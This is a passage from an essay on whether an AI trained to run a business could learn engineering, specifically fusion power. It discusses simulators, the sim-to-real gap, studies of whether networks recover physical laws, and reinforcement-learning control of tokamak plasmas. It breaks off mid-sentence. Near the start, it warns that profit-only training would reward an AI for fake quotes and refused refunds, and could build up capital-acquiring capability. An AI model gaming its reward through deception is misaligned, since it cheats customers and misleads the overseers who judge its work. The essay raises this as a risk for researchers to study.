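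If the retail copy gained nothing, the business might have been too easy, which is a reasonable objection given *AutoVend*. Repeating the experiment with a series of harder and more varied businesses would test this. If transfer to engineering grew steadily along the series, even though none of the businesses involved engineering, that would be evidence that learning to run a business can improve engineering ability, while zero transfer throughout would be evidence against it.

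Such training would be expensive but possible. Andon Labs estimates that one simulated year costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra, so 10,000 attempts would cost about $1 million with Sol or $8 million with Astra, not counting the cost of updating the model. Shorter simulations would cost less and reward the model sooner.

The larger difficulty is that training could also teach the model harmful behaviour. Backlund and Petersson warn that optimising systems for their benchmark may advance the dangerous capabilities it is meant to detect, such as acquiring capital. Rewarding profit alone would also reward fake quotes and refused refunds whenever they made money. Researchers would have to detect those gains and subtract them from the score, and any they missed would still be rewarded.

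## Learning physics from a simulator

A business AI whose data contain no physics might learn some from a simulator, a program that computes how a physical or social system would respond to actions. If someone supplied the equations of plasma physics, as AlphaZero's makers supplied the rules of chess, the AI could practise on millions of simulated reactors without anyone building one.

The idea that a system could learn physics from a simulator combines three claims that need different evidence: that it can learn to predict the simulator's output, that it can work out the laws programmers wrote into the simulator, and that it can use the simulator to learn physics the simulator lacks. Networks often manage the first and sometimes the second, but they can't do the third if the simulator is their only source of information about the world.

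### Two laws with the same orbit

A system can predict something perfectly without having found the law behind it. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of an object that circles a fixed centre at distance 1 and speed 1. The pull towards the centre could weaken with distance *r*, as gravity does (acceleration 1/*r*²), or grow with it, as a spring's pull does (acceleration *r*). Both accelerations equal 1 when *r* is 1, so both laws produce the same circle with the same timing. Even a perfect recording of unlimited length couldn't show which law is correct.

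A different experiment can distinguish the two laws. If the object is released from rest at distance 2, its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the gravity-like law and 2 under the spring-like law. Yuan and Liu suppose that an instrument measures the distance once per release, with random errors of about 0.1. An experimenter who measures at time 0.6 needs three releases to choose between the laws with at most a 1% risk of error. Measuring at time 0.2, when the object has hardly moved under either law, takes 179 releases.

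They also prove more generally that, under certain mathematical conditions, a learner can recover the law to any desired accuracy if and only if the available experiments can distinguish every pair of candidate laws. This holds for every learning method, so training a larger network on longer observations of the same circle would not help.

A simulator that lets the system choose the starting conditions is therefore much more useful than a recording. The system can repeat the release as many times as needed, usually with no measurement error. It could realistically recover the simulator's physical laws this way, although reading the source code would be quicker.

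Suppose the real object obeys the spring-like law, but the programmers thought it obeyed the gravity-like one. Every simulated release from distance 2 will start with an acceleration of 1/4. No experiment inside the simulator can expose the mistake, because its results depend only on the programmers' equation. By the data processing inequality, a system that learns only from a simulator can't have more information about the world than the simulator contains.

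Omitting physics from a simulator has the same effect as getting it wrong. A plasma simulator might treat the reactor's wall as a fixed boundary that never wears away. A system could run it a billion times and become very good at controlling the simulated plasma, but it would learn nothing about how eroded metal affects a real plasma. System B might notice the omission because it had read about erosion in pretraining, but that knowledge would come from physicists' papers rather than the simulator.

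A simulator can still produce results that surprise its programmers, because they can know a law without knowing all its consequences. Newton published his law of gravity in 1687, but it was 1993 before the physicist Cris Moore used a computer to find that three equal masses can follow one another around a figure of eight. A system with a good plasma simulator could likewise invent a magnet shape that no engineer has considered, without needing any new physics.

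### King and Lee on rockets and skyscrapers

The journalist Timothy B. Lee and Isaac King, a reader of Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, discussed in 2023 and 2024 how far a system could get this way. Lee had argued that computer chess gives people the wrong idea about superintelligence. A chess program can look many moves ahead because the rules are fixed and players can see the whole board, but most real problems aren't like that.

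King replied in the comments that the real world also follows fairly simple rules, the laws of physics, and differs from chess mainly in having vastly more possible moves. Even chess has far too many to check, since about 35 options at each turn produce more than 2 million billion sequences of ten moves. Chess programs therefore ignore most of the options and judge positions with rules of thumb, such as counting a rook as five points. King saw no reason why neural networks couldn't learn similar shortcuts for the physical world.

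Lee answered that somebody has to test things. He wrote that a million AIs, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could design a rocket very quickly, but building and launching it would take nearly as long as before. King countered that physical tests are only a convenience for people who lack the computing power to simulate everything.

Lee didn't think anyone would ever have enough computing power to simulate a rocket launch atom by atom. A rough calculation supports him. A gram of hydrogen contains about 6 × 10^23 atoms. A computer that performs 10^18 operations a second would need about a week to perform one operation per atom, and simulations of moving atoms typically need about 10^15 steps for every second of simulated time. So any usable simulator has to simplify, for example by treating a fuel tank as smooth metal. According to Lee, the only way to find out whether a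 simplification is harmless is to compare the simulation with a physical test.

King's best reply was that many of those tests have already happened, and an AI could use the results engineers recorded. He pointed out that people don't build a series of prototype skyscrapers and watch them collapse, and that even a completely new design stands up the first time. If more data can reduce the number of tests from ten to one, he didn't see why it couldn't reduce it to zero.

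The skyscraper example is good evidence that simulation can replace new tests where engineers already have plenty of results from old ones. A new tower uses steel and concrete, which people have been testing for over a century, and the loads on it are mostly familiar. The same calculations would be much less trustworthy for a tower made of a material that nobody had load-tested. King's argument therefore works better for a new warehouse than for the inner wall of a reactor, which must survive years of neutron bombardment.

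In a longer reply, Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, Lee agreed that simulators can teach some physical skills. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, and the hand could then solve a real one, though with significant caveats. The simulation only had to be accurate enough for the skill to carry over. The loss of performance when a system moves from a simulator to the real world, which engineers call the sim-to-real gap, can be small for a simple mechanical task.

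Lee used Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, as an example of a harder task. In 2021, the company said its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. At the time of Lee's article, its cars crashed much less often than human drivers, but this practice had not made them superhuman in every respect. They still had trouble with unusual traffic and with directions from police officers. Lee argued that to simulate an officer accurately, a programmer would have to simulate the officer's brain. Any accuracy the simulator had came from the miles driven on real roads.

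Waymo's difficulties show that a huge amount of practice isn't enough by itself. Simulation may not have been the bottleneck, though, since a system with a better learning method might have learned more from the same 20 billion miles.

Another problem with rockets is that the most dangerous failures are often ones nobody has thought of. For example, fuel sloshing in a tank can push a rocket off course. Programmers can simulate this if they know about it, but then the engineers can also design the tank to prevent it. Otherwise the programmers will probably leave it out, and the simulated rocket will fly perfectly. Lee also mentioned that a supplier might give the wrong specifications for a part, so the simulated rocket would differ from the real one. King thought an AI could inspect the part or make its own, which is reasonable, but inspecting a part is another way of collecting data from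 the world.

An AI that knows the laws of physics also needs to know the starting conditions. Lee gave the example of a government planning an invasion, which can't deduce from physics how many troops the other side has or where they are. A company likewise can't deduce its competitors' plans from physics.

In a comment on Lee's reply, King accepted that a superintelligence would "certainly still need external data" for its simulations. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how much better its simulations would be than human engineers', and how much power this would give it.

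That is a disagreement about numbers. King had already said that a superintelligence could still run tests, as long as it needed few enough of them and ran them quickly. Suppose human engineers need ten prototypes, built one after another, and each takes two years, for a total of 20 years. A system whose better simulator reduces the number to three would need six years, even if it did all its thinking in an instant. It could finish in two years by building all three at once, but then it couldn't use what it learned from one prototype to improve the next. Neither man offered a way to estimate how many prototypes a given project would need, and that number probably differs a lot between bridges and reactors.

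### How errors grow

Even a simulator with no important omissions makes small errors, and over a long simulation they can become large. Most simulators, and most networks trained to imitate them, work in short steps of time and use the result of each step as the starting point for the next. Let *ε* be the new error at each step, and let *g* be the factor by which a step multiplies the error that is already there. If *E*ₙ is the total error after *n* steps, then

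*E*ₙ₊₁ = *gE*ₙ + *ε*.

Starting from no error, this gives

*E*ₙ = *ε*(*g*ⁿ − 1)/(*g* − 1),

or simply *nε* if *g* is 1. With an error of 0.001 per step, 100 steps give a total of 0.1 if the errors only add up. If each step also multiplies the accumulated error by 1.05, the total is about 2.6. After 200 steps, the two figures are 0.2 and about 346.

When each step of a simulation amplifies earlier errors, making the steps more accurate helps little. Reducing the error per step to a tenth would let this simulation run only about 47 more steps before it reached the same total error. This is why weather forecasts improve slowly even though computers have become much faster. But many systems shrink errors. For example, a marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. If *g* is 0.95, the total error never exceeds 0.02, however long the simulation runs.

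Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained a network to predict the orbits of planets. They gave it 50 correct positions and had it generate the next 50, using each prediction as input for the one after. Small errors soon grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The researchers then added random noise to the positions during training to get the network used to imperfect inputs. This made its predictions far more stable, though too much noise made them worse again.

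Measuring the real system also stops errors from building up. If a controller in the example above gets an exact measurement every ten steps, its error never exceeds about 0.013. A simulator can therefore be accurate enough for learning to control a machine but not for predicting how the machine will behave over many years. Researchers have used simulators to learn to control plasmas in tokamaks (doughnut-shaped fusion devices). But a designer choosing a wall that has to last for years can't correct predictions with measurements from the reactor until it is running.

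Searching for the best design makes the sim-to-real gap worse. Suppose a system simulates 1,000 reactor designs that would all really produce 100 megawatts, and the simulator's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 megawatts. The best design will appear to produce about 116 megawatts, but only because the simulator overestimates it the most. When somebody builds it, it will produce 100. Simulating more designs would make the overestimate even larger. Real designs do differ, so a search can still find a better one, but its score in the simulator will usually be too high.

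### Do networks learn the laws?

King had also suggested giving a large network the raw data from physics experiments, such as the million gigabytes or more that the Large Hadron Collider particle accelerator produces every day. He thought a network able to predict physics could also predict people, since people obey physics too. Another commenter wondered whether such a network would develop a theory or just get a feel for what happens next, as people do when they jump or swim.

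Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested something similar on a small scale. They used Newton's laws to simulate planets moving around stars, and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. They trained it on 10 million sequences, each from a different solar system. On solar systems outside the training data, the network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

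The researchers then checked whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between a planet and its star as

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. They trained the network further to output the force on each planet in our own solar system, using 1% of the correct values as examples. A network that had been using Newton's law all along should need few examples. This one predicted the remaining forces badly.

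The researchers also trained the model to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to find simple formulas that summarised its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities did recover the correct law, so the test was fair in that respect.

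Vafa and colleagues found a likely explanation by testing networks that had learned to predict players' moves in the board game Othello. They trained the networks further to output the position of every piece. The networks often got the board wrong, but in ways that left the same moves legal. They seemed to have kept only the information about the board that they needed to predict moves. The orbit network may have done the same with gravity.

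In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and came to a very different conclusion. They suspected that the further training had destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. So they left the network as it was and trained only a linear probe, a formula that estimates the force from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces (1 would be perfect). When they trained the whole network further, the correlation was only 0.05.

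The probe was too simple to have worked out the force by itself, since a similar probe that used only the raw inputs reached just 0.45. The researchers extracted a formula from the probe's estimates that included a 1/*r*² term, as Newton's law does, and another term that they treat as noise. They also found that the damage occurred because the examples in the further training all had a star of the same mass, and the network lost much of its information about speed and distance as it adapted to them.

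Further training can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues trained several networks to predict a simulated supernova, and all did badly. Probes found almost no usable information in them about the gas's energy, as one would expect. But after further training on the energy itself, one network estimated it with an average error of only 18%, which it had learned to do from the test's own examples.

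These results suggest that the orbit network contained information about gravity but didn't apply it to a new task. The probe doesn't show whether the network used that information to make its predictions. Training a probe also requires already knowing the correct forces, which wouldn't be possible with undiscovered physics. The test that Vafa and colleagues used is more relevant to engineering, because an engineer has to apply a law to problems that didn't come up in training. Still, the probe results are good evidence that networks trained on prediction can learn some physics.

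Liu and colleagues found several causes of the original failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided space into 7,000 strips in each direction and given every strip its own arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which strips were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly compute 1/*r*². Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary coordinates, with the noise that kept predictions stable.

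The network then learned different things depending on how much of the past it could see. With 100 past positions, it represented the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less accurately. This resembles the approach of Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. With only two past positions, the network represented the force almost perfectly. Two positions are too few to draw an ellipse, but they are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time Δ*t*,

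next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity. To predict well from two positions, the network has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

So an ordinary network can recover something like Newton's law if its design favors that. But the Kepler-like network made better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise, so training that rewarded only prediction would not have favored Newton's law. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew the form of Newton's laws, although the assumption that only the recent past matters is reasonable for much of physics. All their planets orbited the same star, so the network never had to learn how the star's mass affects the force.

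Evidence from more complicated systems is also mixed. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six video-generating models to show how a hanging object swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. The training rewarded only matching the videos and contained no explicit physics, but one model, Wan, also predicted the motion for earthquakes, objects and scenes that it hadn't encountered in this training.

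*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) is less encouraging. It tested five network designs on eight kinds of physical system and found that their performance depended heavily on the conditions. Larger models and more complex data sometimes helped, but they didn't reliably help under conditions unlike those in training. A new reactor design would probably involve such conditions, since a design that stays within known conditions has less to offer.

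Programmers can help a network learn physics by building some of it in. In *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, Wang and Priye (2026) gave small networks a general structure that prevents them from creating energy out of nothing, and let them learn the details of each system. They tested the networks' stability for up to 100 times as long as the simulations used in training. The networks also gave correct answers when the researchers changed quantities such as gravity to new values, while networks of the same size without this structure did no better than chance. This approach requires somebody to know which structure to build in.

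### Who supplies the simulator?

System A has a profit goal but no plasma simulator, and it can't ask for one. Its makers might train it in a simulated business, but that simulation would contain only the parts of the world that the programmers thought would matter to a business. The vending-machine simulations, for example, contain no physics of electricity. System A would never encounter a plasma in such a simulation, however long it practised there.

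The company could solve this by connecting System A to a plasma simulator, giving it control over the simulated magnets and rewarding it for designs that would make cheaper power. System A might then become very good at designing simulated reactors. But the company would have widened the training domain to include plasma physics, so System A would no longer be learning fusion from business data. To provide the simulator, the company would also need people who had already decided fusion was worth pursuing and knew enough about it to choose the right equations.

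King's ideal simulator, which would compute everything from the laws of physics, would be an exception. It would contain shops, power stations and plasmas, so a system could in principle start with a shop and end up with a reactor. But the system's training domain would then be the entire physical world, and it would still have to take many unprofitable steps before fusion earned anything. Nobody has the computing power to build such a simulator.

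The business would be harder to simulate than the plasma. Lee points out that running a company depends largely on predicting what other people will do, and nobody has equations for that. A system trained entirely in simulation might therefore learn plasma physics better than it learns to run a business.

System B could run an existing simulator if the company gave it a computer and permission. It might know from pretraining which programs physicists use and what those programs leave out, which would help it avoid some of the mistakes System A would make. Like the vending agents, it would keep its findings only in its notes unless the company trained it on the results.

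Only System C could get a simulator as a step towards its profit goal. It might download, buy or write one. To do this well, it would need to know enough physics to recognise a bad simulator, or be good enough at learning to acquire that knowledge. It would also need measurements from real machines to find out where even a good simulator was wrong.

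## Fusion power as a test case

Whether a simulator can teach fusion engineering depends on the part of the job. Engineers have to make the plasma hot and dense enough, control it, build magnets to hold it, protect the walls from neutrons, produce the fuel, and construct a plant they can keep running. Physicists can simulate some of these parts well, and a neural network has already learned to do one of them in simulation. For others, nobody has the measurements needed to tell a good simulator from a bad one.

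### What a fusion plant needs

Most designs burn two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. A deuterium nucleus fuses with a tritium nucleus to produce a helium nucleus and a neutron. The helium carries a fifth of the energy. It has an electric charge, so a magnetic field can keep it in the plasma, where it heats the rest of the fuel. The neutron has no charge, so it flies straight into the wall.

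If the helium supplies enough heat, the plasma needs no outside heating, which physicists call ignition. This depends on the density *n*, the temperature *T* and the energy confinement time *τ*, which is roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat. Multiplying them gives the triple product. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain as measured against the Lawson criterion*, calculate that ignition requires at least

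*nTτ* ≈ 2.9 × 10^21 keV s/m³,

at a temperature of 14 keV, or about 160 million °C. With 10^20 nuclei in each cubic metre, the plasma would have to hold its heat for about 2.1 seconds.

The tokamak record is 7.9 × 10^20, a little over a quarter of that minimum. The American machine TFTR set it in 1995 (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain as measured against the Lawson criteria*). Wurzel and Hsu warn that the triple product can mislead, because higher density can make up for shorter confinement but nothing can make up for the wrong temperature. TFTR set its record with a plasma at 43 keV, far above the ideal temperature, and never released more than 27% as much fusion energy as went into heating the plasma. JET, a tokamak in Britain, reached 64% in 1997 with a lower triple product.

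Only the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at pellets of fuel, has achieved net fusion energy (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*). Its best result as of May 2025 released 4.13 times as much energy as the laser light carried, but this ratio doesn't count the much larger amount of electricity that the lasers use. Wurzel and Hsu think a practical plant would need a ratio of about 20 with magnets or 100 with lasers.

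Stronger magnets make the job easier. If the plasma's pressure stays at a fixed fraction of the magnetic pressure, doubling the field strength allows four times the plasma pressure and about sixteen times the fusion power per cubic metre. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), an American company, is building smaller tokamaks around high-temperature superconducting magnets that it developed with MIT, according to POWER's *Research Brings Results in Search for 'Holy Grail' of Clean Energy*. The equations for such magnets are in textbooks, but some of the knowledge of how to make them reliably is in the company's factory.

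| Part of the job | Published text and computation | Existing experimental data | Experiments not yet done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density, temperature and confinement | Basic equations and approximate simulations | Decades of tokamak measurements | Net energy from a tokamak |
| Plasma control | Most of what shape control needs | Many thousands of test runs on different machines | Preventing sudden losses of plasma at power-plant scale |
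| Magnets | Calculations of fields and forces | Coil tests, some of them private | Years of service inside a working plant |
| Neutron damage | Collisions between neutrons and atoms | Samples from fission reactors | Years of exposure to fusion neutrons in a full-size wall |
| Tritium breeding | Nuclear reactions and estimates for whole designs | Small tests of materials | A plant that makes its own fuel |
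| Construction and maintenance | General engineering methods | Repairs to experimental machines | Running a fusion plant for years |

System B, the pretrained general model, may have read much of what the second column covers, and physicists keep publishing more. In June 2026, for example, CFS published five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of ARC, its planned power plant, as Proctor (2026) reports in *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant*. System B could not learn the results in the last column by reading, because nobody has them.

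### The controller that learned in a simulator

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) showed that a neural network could learn to control plasma in a simulator and then do it on a real machine. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne ran the network on TCV, a research tokamak with a vessel 1.5 metres high.

A tokamak's coils have to hold the plasma in the right place and shape. Tall, narrow plasmas keep their heat better than round ones, but they are unstable. In one of the plasmas Degrave and colleagues studied, a small vertical displacement would grow by about 15% every 0.1 milliseconds without correction, and the plasma would hit the wall in well under a hundredth of a second. Engineers usually build separate controllers for position, current and shape, and must redo much of this work for each new kind of plasma.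 Degrave and colleagues replaced these controllers with one network, which read the TCV tokamak's magnetic sensors and set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. The network had only about 266,000 parameters, because it had to produce each answer within 50 microseconds.

The simulator, FGE, calculated the currents in the coils and the vessel, and found the plasma shape for which the magnetic force balanced the plasma's pressure. It described the plasma's interior with simple curves that had two adjustable numbers, rather than calculating how heat and current spread through the plasma. The researchers randomly varied these numbers and the plasma's electrical resistance from run to run, within ranges taken from TCV experiments. They also added the noise and delays of TCV's equipment. The network therefore had to learn to control the plasma under all these conditions.

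The researchers wrote the reward by hand. At every step, a program compared quantities such as the plasma's current and shape with their targets and gave each a score from 0 to 1. It then combined the scores so that the worst one counted most. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, give one formula for doing this. With equal weights, it is

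*R* = Σ *x* e^(*αx*) / Σ e^(*αx*),

where each *x* is one score and *α* is a negative number. If *α* is −5, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a reward of 0.22, although their average is 0.55. The network can't make up for losing the plasma's shape by getting the current exactly right. If the simulated plasma broke an operating limit, the run ended with a large penalty.

The network got feedback far more often than it would have by waiting for a reactor to make a profit. It received a useful score 10,000 times per simulated second, from 5,000 copies of the simulator running at once. Training usually took one to three days.

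On the real TCV, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed it over to the network after 0.087 seconds. Without further training, the network raised the current, stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 centimetres and then lowered the current. Its typical error in the plasma's shape was 0.75 centimetres, within the 2 centimetres the researchers had considered a reasonable aim. Networks trained for other targets produced several more complicated shapes, and one kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 0.2 seconds of the test.

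One result supports the view that an AI will find means its makers didn't specify. When researchers rewarded a network only for keeping the plasma's position and current steady, it made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. But the simulator included the physics of the instability and the network already controlled the coils, so it needed no new information to find this solution.

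The transfer to TCV worked partly because the researchers knew where the simulator, FGE, was wrong. They penalised the network for entering conditions that FGE represented badly. They also knew that TCV's power supplies could get stuck at zero when a coil's current changed direction, so they taught the network to move the current through zero quickly. But some quantities stayed slightly off target throughout a run. Tracey and colleagues write that such drawbacks had limited the method's use. Their improved version controlled the plasma's shape up to 65% more accurately in simulation and learned new tasks at least three times as fast. They also tested it on TCV.

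The TCV controller shows that the sim-to-real gap can be small enough for a network to learn a real fusion skill in simulation, so simulators are useful for more than games. It doesn't show that a business objective would lead to that skill. Physicists wrote the simulator, FGE, checked it against an existing machine, and chose plasma control as the objective, which is all the resulting network can do.

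### Learning from past experiments

Some plasma behaviour takes too long to simulate from equations during training. One example is the tearing instability, in which the magnetic surfaces that contain the plasma break and reconnect in a different pattern. Heat escapes, and the plasma may then collapse suddenly (a disruption), which can damage the machine.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, used past experiments instead. They first trained a network on measurements from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to predict the plasma's pressure and its risk of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. This network then served as the simulator in which a second network learned to adjust the heating power and the plasma's shape. If *β* is the predicted pressure (on a standard scale), *T* here is the predicted tearing risk and *k* is the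 highest risk allowed, the reward was

*R* = *β* if *T* < *k*, and *R* = *k* − *T* otherwise.

If the risk limit *k* is 0.5, a plasma with a pressure of 2.3 and a risk of 0.4 has a reward of 2.3. If the controller raises the pressure to 2.5 and the risk rises to 0.6, the reward falls to −0.1 because the risk is above the limit.

On DIII-D, controllers with *k* set to 0.5 and 0.7 kept the plasma going until the planned end of the experiment. The most cautious one, with *k* at 0.2, failed. The prediction network would have given 300 milliseconds' warning of the instability. The controller tried to reduce the heating, but it was already at the operators' minimum, which the researchers hadn't included in the training.

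Another AI-controlled run disrupted after the machine lost control of the plasma current for an unrelated reason. Nearly all the runs before the AI took over had also disrupted, but they aren't a fair comparison, because in some of them the instability began before the AI controller had started. Seo and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. Wang, Pau and colleagues also combined a learned model of plasma behaviour with experiments, in their case to shut plasmas down safely (*Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, 2025).

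A simulator that learns from measurements can capture effects that nobody can calculate quickly, but only for conditions that somebody has already tried. Degrave and colleagues considered using TCV's old data but saw that there would be little or none for a new plasma shape, whereas equations could still predict how the plasma would behave. A reactor much more powerful than any existing machine is hard for both methods, because it has no past data and may depend on effects that the equations leave out.

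### Fusion research in 2025 and 2026

AI control has since spread to more machines. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists five tokamaks on which researchers have demonstrated magnetic control by reinforcement learning, including TCV, DIII-D and China's EAST. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that controllers reached their targets on DIII-D in the first run, without extra tuning. It attributes much of this to a simulator that, unlike FGE, also modelled changes in the plasma's temperature and density. But AI control is not yet in everyday use. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) describes precise control on TCV with a related method and leaves routine operation to future work.

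Adishchev and colleagues trained a controller for a longer task in a simulator of EAST. The controller starts with a small round plasma touching the inner wall and has to enlarge it into a shape that the magnetic field holds clear of the wall. It can earn a fairly high reward just by keeping the small plasma steady, so the researchers added an extra reward for making the change. This was possible because they already knew what the next stage looked like. In 1,024 simulated tests, the controller made the change in 86% and held the new shape to the end in 58%. At the highest currents, only 28% lasted to the end, though some of those targets may be impossible on the real machine.

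Under an October 2025 agreement with DeepMind, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) uses TORAX, DeepMind's open-source plasma simulator, to prepare for SPARC, a tokamak meant to demonstrate net energy. *With AI alliance, Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* explains that TORAX can join several AI models into one simulation. At the time, CFS expected to turn SPARC on fully in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). By May 2026, CFS was still installing half of the vacuum vessel and planned to start SPARC in 2027, according to a news report quoted in Brothers Judd Blog's *THE FUTURE ALWAYS HAPPENS FASTER THAN YOU EXPECT* (2026).

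CFS is also working with Nvidia and Siemens to build a digital twin (a detailed virtual copy) of SPARC. The twin will learn from each of SPARC's pulses, according to Antipov (2026), in *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками*. That learning can't begin until SPARC has run its first pulse.

DeepMind also interviewed 25 experts about the data that AI needs for fusion. The resulting paper, *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes* (Griffin, Wallace and Brown, April 2026), found that magnetic fusion has plenty of raw data but little that researchers have checked and labelled. The well-checked datasets may cover only a few hundred or a few thousand runs. Experiments are so expensive that scientists prefer ones that are unlikely to fail, so many of the data come from similar conditions and are a poor basis for predicting failures. AI models can already predict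 past disruptions accurately, but nobody has shown that they can predict future ones on more powerful machines early enough to stop them.

JET ran for 40 years, and most of its data are still raw. Many of the important findings are in scientists' logbooks. Companies generally can't use the data, and releasing them may require agreement from all of JET's original European partners. Even a well-funded AI would therefore not automatically get the fusion knowledge that already exists. Griffin and colleagues recommend releasing at least 30% of the JET data by 2028. They also propose Fusion-Bench, a test of how well language models understand fusion, which would help show how much System B has learned about it.

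### Neutrons and tritium

Neutron damage and tritium breeding are the hardest cases for the claim that an AI could learn fusion from a simulator. Each deuterium-tritium reaction releases a neutron with 14.1 million electronvolts of energy, several times that of a typical neutron from a fission reactor. In the wall, neutrons knock atoms out of place and turn some into other elements. Some of those changes release helium, which can collect in bubbles and make steel brittle.

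Physicists can simulate single collisions well, but a wall's strength depends on what trillions of displaced atoms do over the following years. No computer can follow the atoms one by one for that long, so physicists combine simplified models of different scales and have to check the result against real metal. Samples from fission reactors help, but those reactors produce less helium in steel than a fusion reactor would for the same number of displaced atoms.

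In 2023, JET released 69 megajoules of fusion energy in one run, the most of any tokamak. A plant producing a gigawatt of fusion power would release that much in 0.07 seconds. No reactor wall has been exposed to anything close to a year of fusion at that power. If one simulator predicted that a wall would last three years and another predicted twelve, no existing machine could show directly which was right. An AI could practise in either simulator indefinitely and learn to build walls that last there, but they might not last in a real plant.

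In tritium breeding, the problem is instead that small errors matter a great deal. Tritium is scarce, so a plant has to make its own by surrounding the plasma with a blanket that contains lithium. When a neutron hits a lithium nucleus, it can produce a tritium nucleus. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so there are no neutrons to spare. Some neutrons hit steel or escape through gaps, so designers add beryllium or lead, from which a fast neutron can knock out a second neutron.

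A plant producing a gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium a year. If the blanket makes 1.05 tritium nuclei for each one burned, the plant gains 2.8 kilograms a year before other losses. If the true ratio is 0.98, the plant loses 1.1 kilograms a year and eventually has to buy tritium or shut down. The two ratios differ by only 7%. An error of that size in the plasma's shape might not matter, because sensors would detect it and the coils could correct it within milliseconds, but correcting the blanket could mean rebuilding the inside of a radioactive machine.

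The underlying nuclear reactions are well known, so a simulation can start from established physics. But it also has to include every pipe and gap, and the tritium that gets trapped in metal or decays before the plant can use it. Engineers can test pieces of a blanket separately, but nobody has run a complete one around a power-producing plasma. SPARC won't settle either question, because it is designed to demonstrate net energy, not to run for years as a power plant.

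### Fewer and better-chosen experiments

King gave Lee the best reply, that an AI with a good simulator could still run tests as long as it needed only a few. Even a rather inaccurate simulator can be valuable for deciding what to test.

Suppose that engineers have 1,000 candidate alloys for a reactor wall, of which five would work, and a neutron source that holds 50 samples and takes two years per exposure. If the engineers choose the 50 at random, they have about a 23% chance of including at least one good alloy. If a simulator ranks the alloys instead, and each good one has an even chance of reaching the top 50, that chance rises to about 97%. The simulator would probably save several rounds of testing, even though it misses half of the good alloys on average.

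Researchers already use AI to choose the settings for their next plasma experiment and to speed up simulations of how materials resist radiation, according to Griffin and colleagues. In a press release from Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS, 2026), its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, says that the digital twin will "compress years of manual experimentation into weeks of virtual optimization". He has an obvious interest in saying so, and SPARC hasn't yet run, but the claim is plausible for questions that the twin's models already answer well. According to the same release, CFS will compare the twin with results from the real machine, which suggests that simulation alone isn't enough.

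The alloy example assumes that the simulator is better than chance, which is hard to check for neutron damage. A model that learned from fission data might favour alloys that survive displaced atoms but crack when helium builds up. Its top 50 could then contain no good alloy. Even perfectly chosen samples would need the two-year exposure. A stronger neutron source could deliver the same number of collisions sooner, but damage that builds up quickly doesn't always have the same effect, because the metal has less time to repair itself.

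Engineers may not need complete scientific understanding, though. Some experts whom Griffin and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether fusion should aim for that or for machines that work despite imperfect data. A company could replace its reactor's walls every two years, study the old ones and improve the next set. This would shorten the research before the first plant, but the plant would stand idle during each replacement, and the company would do the missing experiments at its own expense.

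## Acquiring a missing ability after deployment

System C, the general agent that keeps learning and acquiring resources after deployment, can start without knowing how to build a reactor. It could study, run experiments, train or buy a specialised model, or pay people who already have the skill. All of these take time and money, so an agent with a profit goal first has to decide whether fusion is worth it.

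### Whether fusion would pay

A company values a dollar saved in 15 years less than a dollar today, because it could invest today's dollar in the meantime. Suppose it can earn a return of *r* a year elsewhere, and a fusion plant would open in *T* years and then save *S* at the end of every year, for ever. Those savings are worth

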